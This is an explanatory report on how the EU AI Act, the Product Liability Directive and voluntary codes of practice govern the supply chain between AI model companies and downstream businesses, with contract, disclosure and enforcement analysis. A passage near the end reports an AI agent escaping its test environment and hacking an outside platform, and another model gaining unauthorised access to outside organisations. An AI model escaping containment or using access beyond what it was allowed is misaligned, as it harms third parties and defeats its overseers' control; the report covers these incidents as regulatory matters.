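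The other set comes from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), a British association for technology law. *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), which SCL describes as high-level guidance, runs to more than 50 pages and supplements a more general set from October 2023. It is meant for commercial contracts, so it suits the software firm better than the procurement clauses do. But it dates from October 2024, before the Omnibus, so a firm that uses it should check every date and add the items that Article 25(2) now lists, such as known failure modes and access for testing.

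### How much can customers negotiate?

Templates help only if the supplier is willing to use them. A customer can accept OpenAI's agreement by clicking "I agree" or by using the service. Larger customers may get better terms, since OpenAI's usage policies allow written exceptions for specific partners, but a start-up that spends €4,000 a month has little to offer in return for an exception.

Most of the published evidence on bargaining power is complaints and informed opinion. For example, Punzi and colleagues, some of whom work at a large Italian bank, argue that model companies have the stronger position. They say the issue has also been raised by the Luxembourg fund industry's association, which responded in October 2025 to the Commission's call for evidence on simplifying digital rules. If banks and investment funds struggle to get information, smaller firms are unlikely to find it easier.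 Neither example shows how often a model company has refused a specific request.

State of AI gives figures for the wider market, which it attributes to a March 2025 benchmark by TermScout, a contract-review company, and Stanford's CodeX centre. According to this second-hand account, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, 33% offer an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17% promise that their product will match its documentation. OpenAI's terms do all three. Its customers therefore get more than most AI customers do on indemnity and documentation, so unusually harsh terms do not explain the weak position of the software firm in the example.

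Model companies also have reasons to limit what they promise. A company with thousands of customers cannot easily negotiate with each one, and it doesn't control how they write their prompts or choose their cut-off scores. Schnurr warns that if the duties to help are too broad or uncertain, suppliers may stop selling to makers of high-risk systems. That is a good reason to cap the supplier's liability for the customer's product, but a less convincing reason to withhold notice of a new model version, which is easy to give and which the customer cannot get elsewhere.

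### Liability to people who are injured

Contracts have even less effect on the rights of people outside them. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the date given before a correction in May. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

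An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

The directive will rarely help a rejected job applicant, because it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally. An applicant who suffered discrimination would have to rely on national equality law, which the directive leaves intact. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

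The directive matters more when the same model goes into a physical product. Suppose an appliance maker sells an oven that takes spoken instructions and sends them to the model through an API. The model responds to "keep it warm until six" with the wrong setting, the oven runs at full heat all night, and the fire destroys the owner's kitchen. Under this directive, the owner can claim for the kitchen but not for the oven itself.

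| Company | Position under the directive | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Oven maker | Liable as manufacturer, including for a defective component it chose to build in | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time |
| Model company | Liable if its component was defective and made the oven defective | The oven's design or the oven maker's instructions caused the defect |
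| Shop that sells the oven under its own brand | Liable as manufacturer | Same as for the oven maker |
| Business that substantially modifies the oven and resells it | Liable as manufacturer | The defect is in a part it did not change |
| Ordinary shop | Liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request | It answered the request in time |

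The directive does not mention AI models. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that recital 13 treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. The oven's AI model probably counts as a component even though it runs on the model company's servers, because components include digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions.

The model company's best defence is likely to be that a general-purpose model will sometimes misunderstand speech, and that a safe oven would switch itself off regardless. Courts will have to decide when an error is a defect in the model and when it is a foreseeable limit that the product maker should have designed around. Having documented the error rate would help the model company's case, which gives it a reason to disclose known faults.

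Companies remain responsible for software they control after a sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the cause was a software update within its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. The oven maker therefore has good reason to insist on notice of changes to the model.

### Modifying a product

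Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law determines what counts as "substantial" under the directive. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the manufacturer's risk assessment and creates or increases a hazard.

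That fallback test does not depend on compute. A business that fine-tunes a downloaded model might use far less than a third of the original training compute, and so have no duties as a model provider under the AI Act, but still count as the manufacturer of a modified product. If it removed the model's safety training and someone was hurt, it could not easily defend itself by arguing that the change was small.

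The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes such a model and a company builds it into an oven, the company, not the volunteer, is liable under the directive.

### What a contract can still do

Article 15 of the directive bars contracts from limiting or excluding a company's liability to the injured person. The oven's owner can claim the full loss from the model company even if the company's terms cap liability at 12 months' fees. The directive also has no equivalent of the AI Act's exception for rebranding, so a shop that puts its name on the oven is liable to the owner whatever it has agreed with the maker.

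Contracts can still affect who ultimately bears the loss. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the owner can claim all of it from any one of them, and the company that pays may seek a contribution from the others under national law. Suppose a fault in the model caused the fire, the damage cost €80,000, and the oven maker had paid the model company €30,000 in the previous year. On terms like OpenAI's, if the oven maker paid the owner, it might recover no more than €30,000 from the model company. If the owner sued the model company instead, that company could demand the whole €80,000 from the oven maker under the customer's indemnity. The national law that governs the contract determines whether a court would enforce either term.

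The directive regulates only one such arrangement. A manufacturer that builds in software from a micro or small enterprise can agree in advance not to seek a contribution from that enterprise. This could help a start-up sell a speech module for the oven to a large manufacturer without risking bankruptcy over one fire, though the start-up would still be liable to the owner. A large model company does not qualify, even if it supplies its model through a small subsidiary, because the directive counts linked companies together.

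The oven maker also needs the model company's help with evidence. If the owner has a plausible claim, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the owner shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The oven maker can rebut these presumptions, but the records that would help it may be on the model company's servers. Its contract should therefore require the model company to keep those records and supply them if someone sues. Claims can arrive up to ten years after a product goes on sale, by which time the model company may have withdrawn the version involved.

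## What have the codes of practice changed so far?

Standard contracts give the software firm little right to information about the model inside its ranking tool. The GPAI code offers more, including answers to justified questions, normally within 14 days. The marking code sets out a way for model companies to help their customers mark AI-generated content.

Both codes are voluntary, so they show how much information companies pass down the supply chain by choice. Outsiders can count the signatures and read what companies publish, but not what a model company sends its customers in confidence, which is probably how the software firm would get many of its answers.

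### Who signed the GPAI code

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026 the European Commission listed only 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. The Commission notes that new signatures can take time to appear, but that would not explain why the list is shorter than a year earlier.

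xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said at the time that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. The European Commission expects it to show by other means that it complies with the Act on transparency and copyright. The transparency chapter is the one that matters most to customers, so a firm that builds on xAI's Grok models has its rights under Article 53 but not the 14-day deadline.

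Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for model developers and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and the Israeli company AI21 Labs are not on the list of signatories either. The code therefore covers most of the large companies that sell access to models through an API, but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, three of the best-known developers of models that anyone can download.

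According to the European Commission, signing the code makes it easier to show compliance, but a company that leaves out a chapter loses that benefit for the subjects the chapter covers. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that the AI Office also gives signatories particular support, while other providers have to report how they intend to comply.

Signatories make their promises to the Commission, not to their customers, so the software firm probably can't sue a signatory for missing the 14-day deadline unless the firm's contract includes that deadline.

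The signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to make them apply the code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that at the meeting of 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how studying the way people use a model after release can help to assess systemic risks. Much of that use happens in customers' products, so this would send information from downstream businesses to model providers rather than the reverse. There seems to be no public account of a meeting on the transparency chapter, and nothing yet shows that the taskforce has improved the information downstream businesses receive.

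### What model companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic study, is the broadest survey of what model companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each point independently and agreed 89% of the time.

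The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall may be partly because the researchers replaced 55 questions and made others stricter. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies did best on the 36 "downstream" indicators, scoring 17.8 on average. In the index, "downstream" covers everything that happens after a model's release, including government contracts and protection for whistleblowers, so the result is less encouraging for the software firm than it sounds. Much of what a product maker needs is in another part of the index, on the model itself. The table lists some relevant points from both parts.

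| Information | Companies that published it, of 13 | What the ranking tool's maker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use; permitted and prohibited uses | 13 | Whether it may build a hiring tool |
| Change log | 13 | Which changes the company has announced |
| Results of capability tests | 12 | Which model to try first |
| Rules for numbering and retiring versions | 7 at most | Whether it can stay on one version |
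| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 | Some of the model's known problems |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 | Whether it gets the same results |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | Whether the model had already seen the answers |

Six companies scored zero on a group of questions about basic facts such as the model's size and architecture. Four of them (Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) had signed the whole GPAI code, and Annex XII says downstream providers must receive both facts. The scores are not evidence that the companies broke the rules, because the models fall under the grace period for older models and the companies may have given customers the information privately.

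Signatories scored an average of 11.2 points higher on the index than non-signatories, with xAI counted as a signatory. This difference provides very little evidence about the code's effect, because the models dated from May 2025 or earlier, the code appeared while the researchers were collecting data, and Wan and colleagues believe that the code had not yet influenced the scores. Rishi Bommasani, one of the leaders of the index, also helped to write the code.

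The groups are also small. Based on the published averages, the eight signatories averaged about 45 points and the other five about 34. Without IBM, which scored 95, the gap would shrink to about 4 points. Without AI21 Labs instead, the highest-scoring non-signatory at 66, it would grow to about 19.

A company's transparency score seems to depend more on who its customers are than on whether it signed the code. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, and all three sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so ask harder questions about it than consumers do. AI21 Labs did well without signing, while Mistral, which signed the whole code, was among the three lowest scorers. However, ten of the 23 companies the researchers contacted are missing from the index, and one that declined said such transparency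 was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers.

The researchers found one change that the code probably prompted. Google's safety framework now covers harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code. That may make Google's models safer, but the maker of a hiring tool learns nothing from it about how those models read CVs.

### Can customers tell which version they are using?

A newer study, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), looks at notice of model changes, and the software firm needs that notice every week. The study scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions about versions, change logs, retirement of old models and similar matters. One researcher scored the companies from public documents and ordinary API access, and another checked the evidence. The average score was 44% of the maximum.

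The table sets their scores beside the two codes. The column on the marking code covers its section for providers.

| Company | GPAI code | Marking code | Score for disclosing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Signed | Signed | 63% |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | 62% |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | 54% |
| Google | Signed | Signed | 49% |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | 41% |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Not signed | 41% |
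| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | 41% |
| AI21 Labs | Not signed | Not signed | 34% |
| Meta | Not signed | Signed | 22% |

The five companies that signed the whole GPAI code score 54% on average, and the other four average 34%, although Mistral, a signatory, scored no higher than DeepSeek, which did not sign. This is the best statistical evidence so far that signatories behave differently, but it is weak because it covers only nine companies and there are no earlier scores to show whether the signatories improved after signing or were already more open.

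All nine companies give their models dated or numbered names, but they often also use a general name that they move from one version to the next. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. If a firm built its ranking tool on such a name, the rankings could change even if the firm's own software didn't. Five companies document how to stay on a fixed version, and only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to.

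No company published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests is the one described in its safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking, or forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside testing. Some of those terms may be aimed at rivals, but they could easily lead a customer to test less.

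The GPAI code helps only partly with unannounced changes. Signatories must update their documentation when something relevant changes, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that rules of this kind seldom define which changes count. Many changes also happen outside the model. For example, if the provider adjusted a safety filter so that it blocked CVs mentioning weapons training, former soldiers might drop out of a hiring tool's rankings even though the model had not changed. The researchers propose requiring companies to disclose changes that add a capability, noticeably shift the model's behaviour or replace certain components.

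Firms that rent a model from a cloud host may get a slightly different model from the one the developer's documentation describes, so they also have reason to ask the host about changes. Of seven hosts in the study, six met three of four transparency criteria and one met two. The main gaps were in disclosing quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely so that it costs less to run) and changes made by the original developer.

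*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gives a more favourable picture. It includes 21 questions on documentation, based on the AI Act, on which 39 models from 13 developers averaged 64%. Apertus 70B scored highest. Its developer, the Swiss AI initiative, designed it with the Act in mind but has not signed the GPAI code. Two of Meta's Llama models tied for third place with models from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anyone can download every model in the top ten, and developers of downloadable models tend to publish more, so the average is probably a poor guide to models sold only through an API.

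### The training-data summaries

The Act requires both signatories and non-signatories to publish summaries of their training content, so comparing when they published is an indirect test of the code. If signing made companies more willing to publish, the signatories should have been among the first.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish a summary of training data began for new models, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both had published only very brief descriptions of their data, far less detailed than the template requires. Mistral had put a short section on data in its technical documentation, though this falls short of a completed form. The section's title repeats the wording of an item in Annex XII almost exactly, so Mistral may have been writing with its duty to businesses that build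 on its models in mind.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search did find four, from Hugging Face, Swiss AI, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. Of those four providers, only Bria AI is on the Commission's list of signatories. The paper also assesses a similar document that Microsoft had published for its Phi-4 model without calling it a public summary.

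The researchers split the template into 242 checks, scored each 0, 0.5 or 1, and weighted the checks by importance. One person scored each document and a second verified the result. The first figure below measures how clear and complete a document is, and the second measures how easily people can find and use the information.

| Model | Published by | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
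| Apertus | Swiss AI | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft, a signatory, scored lowest. It answered a question about public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information, and it left out the section on user data. Microsoft may not have meant the document as its legal summary. The researchers chose the weights using their own judgement, but the gap is so wide that different weights would hardly change the order.

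SpeakLeash's summary shows how useful a good one can be to a downstream business. SpeakLeash used the template's optional comments field to explain that its training data came largely from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. If the software firm wanted to rank Polish CVs, it would learn more about the model's training languages from that field than from the GPAI code's form.

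The large companies began to publish their summaries during 2026. By the middle of the year, Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries on a personal website, had found them for eleven models from seven providers. The providers included Google, OpenAI and Meta but not Anthropic or Mistral, even though Meta had refused the code and Anthropic and Mistral had signed it. Blankvoort and Pandit belong to the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* included summaries from both Anthropic and Mistral. A later count, in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, reached 80.

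The rise from four summaries to 80 is the largest measured change in conduct in this area. Its timing suggests that companies responded more to the prospect of fines in August 2026 than to the code, which many had signed a year earlier. Some of the rise occurred because companies released more models to which the duty applied, and because the researchers had more time to search for documents that were often hard to find. They found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident.

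A summary can also cover several versions of a model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to all later releases of that model, so a customer that moves to a newer version may find no new information. Even a complete summary is fairly coarse. For example, it reports the size of each kind of data in broad bands, which is why Maynard thinks the summaries are mainly useful for comparing companies.

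### What customers receive in private

None of these researchers asked downstream businesses what they had received. Their results would not distinguish a signatory that confidentially sends every customer a completed form from one that ignores every request. The GPAI code accepts private disclosure, so a low public score is not evidence that a signatory has broken its promise.

It is therefore unknown how many signatories give customers the form without being asked, as the European Commission expects, or how many answer questions within 14 days. The complaints from a bank and a fund industry association do not settle this. It is also unclear whether businesses have tried to use the code, and many small firms may not know that they can.

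A trade association could fairly easily test how signatories respond to their customers' questions. It could have 20 members each send the same five questions to the signatories they buy from, then record how many got an answer, how long it took and how many replies cited trade secrets. The association would also need to check the answers, because a prompt reply that repeats the public documentation is of little use. The AI Office could ask signatories for similar figures through the taskforce.

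### Does the code only repeat the Act?

Even a signatory that fully complies with the code may leave the software firm without the evidence it needs, because the code's form follows the lists in Annexes XI and XII, which don't include test results or known failures. Punzi and colleagues examined both the Act and the code and still found such gaps. Veale and Quintais are more critical, arguing that the code omits or misstates some of the Act's requirements.

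In the European Commission's copy of the code, the chairs who drafted the transparency chapter introduce the form as a way to bring together the information that the two annexes require. Although they were describing the form's scope, their description suggests an answer to critics. The code helps companies prove that they comply with the law, so it is an odd place to add duties that lawmakers left out. Meta already thought the code went too far.

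That is a fair defence for leaving out the training method and energy use. Lawmakers reserved those details for the authorities, and experts drafting a voluntary code had little reason to overrule them. The defence is weaker for known failures, because Article 53 also requires documentation that explains a model's limitations. The drafters could have added a field for error rates or known weaknesses without going beyond the Act, but they left customers to ask for such details case by case.

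The code's deadline and contact details make it easier for the software firm to ask a question, but they do less to settle which questions a model company has to answer.

### The marking code

Independent experts, including Dino Pedreschi, a co-author of the Punzi study, drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The first section covers the marking duties of system providers, and the second covers the labelling duties of deployers. The EU has designed a set of icons for deployers. A business can sign either section or both, but it cannot choose individual commitments within a section.

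A company that supplies only a model has no marking duty but can still sign the first section, as can firms that sell watermarking or detection tools. Both can sign because their help makes it easier for system providers to comply. This part of the code could pass information down the supply chain, for example to a firm that sells an image generator built on another company's model.

The code has many more signatories than the GPAI code. 高 counted more than 180 organisations on the first list, and by 18 November 2026 the European Commission listed 266. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, including 56 that had signed both. Signatories include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and Ashby, which makes recruitment software. The total slightly overstates the code's reach, since 14 are local offices of two advertising and media agencies, McCann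 and Universal Media.

The code is popular partly because far more businesses generate content with AI than train large models. Another reason is that a business that does not sign may have to convince each of several national authorities that its own methods are adequate, according to the European Commission. Signatories can rely on the same measures throughout the EU. This helps small companies a great deal, and about half of the signatories in July were small or recently founded.

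Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed both the GPAI code and the providers' section of the marking code. Meta refused to sign the GPAI code but signed the providers' section of the marking code, so it has not rejected voluntary codes in general. Amazon signed the GPAI code but not the providers' section, and xAI has not signed any part of the marking code.

The maker of the image generator can't tell from those signatures whether the images it gets through an API carry a watermark, so it still has to ask the model provider. The large model companies also sell finished products such as chatbots, whose output they have to mark anyway, and the Commission's list does not show in which role each company signed.

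There is very little evidence on how well marking works in practice. 高 reported OpenAI's account of its own watermarks, but that account is not a test of them. The grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December, so it is also early to judge. In the meantime, the firm can run a small test by generating 100 images through the API, cropping and compressing them as its customers would, and counting how many the model company's detector still recognises.

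## What happens when a model provider does not meet its duties?

Suppose the model company in the hiring example never answers the software firm's request for the Annex XII documentation. The codes of practice give the firm no way to force an answer, but Article 53 is law, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The firm can complain to the AI Office but can't claim compensation there, and its own duties continue whatever the AI Office decides.

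### Who supervises whom

Under Article 88, only the Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The main exception is in Article 75(1), as rewritten by the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under that article, the AI Office supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

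| Company and product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Model company, for its model | AI Office |
| Model company, for a ranking tool on its own model | AI Office |
| Software firm, for a ranking tool on another company's model | National authority |
| Retailer, for its use of either tool | National authority |
| Model company, for a medical device on its own model | National authority |
| EU institution that uses an AI system | European Data Protection Supervisor |

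National authorities still supervise AI in medical devices, critical infrastructure and the courts, along with some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

Two ranking tools that run on the same model and do the same job can therefore have different supervisors. The authority that examines the software firm's tool may need facts about a model it does not supervise. If it can't get them itself, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

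### What the AI Office can do to a model provider

The Omnibus did not change the powers over models in Articles 91 to 93. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, through an API or with access to the source code. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks.

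Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Article 53, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, so a case can end without a formal measure.

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also prompt action by issuing an alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate a model and request measures. Alerts concern systemic risks, so missing documentation for a hiring tool would not justify one.

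The Omnibus gave the AI Office tougher powers over the systems it supervises. It can enter and seal business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. These powers do not extend to the models themselves, so a company that refused to answer questions about its chatbot could face daily penalties, but would face an ordinary fine for refusing to answer questions about the underlying model.

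The Commission must also set out the procedure for fining model providers. PPC Land, a news site on digital advertising, reports that the Commission published draft rules on investigations and fines on 12 March 2026. The site's later account of the complaints channel mentions no final version.

### How large the fines can be

| Breach | Maximum fine | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model duties; refusing information, access or measures (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Commission |
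| Duties for high-risk systems; failure to help under Article 25(2) or (4) (Article 99) | Same, but whichever is lower for small and mid-sized firms | National authority, or AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Misleading answers to authorities about a system (Article 99) | €7.5 million or 1%, with the same rule for small and mid-sized firms | Same as above |

Article 101 does not set a lower maximum fine for small companies. A model start-up with turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined €15 million, while a software firm with the same turnover could be fined at most €300,000 for breaching the high-risk rules. The Commission must still keep its fines proportionate and take account of commitments a company has made under a code of practice.

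The 2024 text did not list Article 25 among the duties whose breach can lead to a fine. The new Article 99(4)(da) adds the "obligations of providers and operators" under Article 25(2) and (4), but it has no practical effect until those duties start to apply.

If the model company then refused to help the software firm, any fine would probably come from a national authority. The Commission's exclusive power over models covers Chapter V of the Act, and the duty to help is in Article 25, which is part of Chapter III. This is open to some dispute, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine model providers for breaching "the relevant provisions" of the Act without listing them. The Act also doesn't specify which country's authority should act against a supplier with customers across the EU.

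Some suppliers may not face the fine, because it applies to operators. The Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that supplies an ordinary text extractor for CVs may be none of these, even though paragraph 4 requires it to agree in writing on the help it will give.

Paragraph 4 also binds the maker of the high-risk system, so if there is no written agreement, the software firm has arguably breached it too. The firm should therefore keep a record of its attempts to get an agreement.

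### How a downstream provider complains

Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain about a model provider. The European Commission's page *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, explains how to do so.

The software firm should first ask the model company for the documentation and keep the correspondence. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is a web form for such requests, and Google has a similar page, *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*. The firm should also check when the model first went on the market, because a complaint about a model still in its grace period would be premature.

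The firm then fills in the Commission's template in any official EU language, signs it and emails it to the AI Office. It must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider. Article 89(2), as worded on ai-act-law.eu, also requires it to give the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why it believes the provider broke them. The Commission encourages supporting evidence, so the firm might attach its unanswered request and a list of the parts of the ranking tool's technical file that it can't complete without a reply.

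The retailer can't complain through this channel because it has not built a system on the model. A firm still choosing a model may not be able to either. Article 53 entitles it to the documentation, but the Act defines a downstream provider as one that "integrates" a model. A model company could therefore ignore a prospective customer without giving that customer a clear right to complain.

The Commission also limits the complaint channel to Articles 53 to 55, although Article 89(2) covers any alleged infringement of the Act. If the dispute is about help under Article 25, the software firm would have to complain to a national authority under Article 85. The Commission has a separate complaint tool for AI systems, but it covers only those that the AI Office supervises.

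The firm gets a reference number after submitting the complaint. The Commission examines the complaint and tells the firm if it is ineligible or outside the AI Office's remit. The Commission gives no deadline for a decision and does not promise to open an investigation. By contrast, the Omnibus requires an answer within four months when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system it supervises.

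The Act does not let the AI Office award damages to a firm that complains about a model provider, or order the provider to give the firm documents. The firm would have to seek damages in court, and any documents the provider hands over under Article 91 go to the Commission. The firm could still benefit indirectly if the Commission required the provider to comply with Article 53.

### Why a small customer might not complain

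The Commission requires complainants' names and contact details so that it can assess complaints properly. It promises confidentiality, but PPC Land reports, citing the complaint channel's privacy statement, that the parties concerned, including the company, get access to the file when they exercise their rights of defence. The Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the file.

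A software firm that spends €4,000 a month would therefore be accusing a supplier that it may depend on for every product it sells. The supplier could make business harder for the firm without cutting off access, for example by answering support requests slowly or refusing an exception to its usage policies. The firm would also gain little advantage over its competitors, since better documentation would go to all the supplier's customers.

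The complaint could also draw attention to the firm that files it. National authorities can receive information from the file where they need it for enforcement. Once the high-risk duties apply, a firm that says in its complaint that it cannot complete its technical documentation is admitting a problem with its own product.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from individuals "professionally connected" to model providers. An employee of the provider clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that an engineer at one of its customers does.

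Several customers could complain at the same time, which would make it harder for the model provider to single one out. A trade association could coordinate the complaints and draft a common description of the problem, but each firm would still have to sign its own.

It is unclear how often firms have used the channel. The Commission handles complaints confidentially and does not give a figure on the channel's page.

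### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests suggest that the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models qualify as general-purpose or carry systemic risk, written their documentation and appointed an EU representative. The AI Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

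The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but must not give misleading answers. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, so a provider would be unwise to assume from the title that it may decline to answer.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU's requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies. In October, she said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models and covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out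 of.

None of these public descriptions mentions whether customers receive the information they are owed. The questions about documentation may have covered this, but the AI Office's visible priorities are security and copyright.

The best-known cases also concern security. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report, both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

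Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. But the Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The investigations would face a legal obstacle because both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real systems, but neither company had planned a real-world test. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers such failures.

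These cases will show how the Commission uses its powers, but they will settle little about what a model company owes its customers. The AI Office may also have to delay action on missing documents because it is small. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. Across the whole office, 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure.

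### Are national authorities ready?

National authorities will matter more to the software firm than the AI Office will, because they will supervise its ranking tool and probably enforce Article 25.

On 6 August 2026, four days after the transparency duties began, Denmark had still not named a national supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). There seems to be no reliable count of how many of the 27 member states have a working authority, and a legal designation alone would not show that an authority has staff who can assess a hiring tool. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that enforcement will depend on member states designating authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

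Authorities have until December 2027 to get ready to oversee hiring tools. If they are not ready by then, they may leave the software firm's competitors unchecked, and the firm would have no effective authority to complain to if its supplier refused to help.

### If the Commission restricts or withdraws a model

The Commission would be unlikely to take a model off the market over a missing document, since it could require the provider to supply it. It might remove a model over a serious security failure, and the software firm could then lose its model because of a breach that had nothing to do with hiring.

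Article 93 gives customers no notice period and no right to a hearing. If the model company switched off its API in the EU, the ranking tool would stop working for every employer that uses it. The firm would have to move to another model, repeat its tests for accuracy and bias, and possibly carry out a new conformity assessment.

A downloaded model would keep running, but its legal position is less clear. The Commission addresses its request to the model provider, not to the provider's customers. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, so it does not specify whether businesses must delete their copies of a recalled model. The firm should ask the AI Office before selling more products that contain the model.

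Having to replace a model could be even worse for the maker of an older tool, because the replacement might count as a significant design change and end the tool's exemption from the high-risk duties. The Act has no exception for changes forced by a regulator's action against a supplier.

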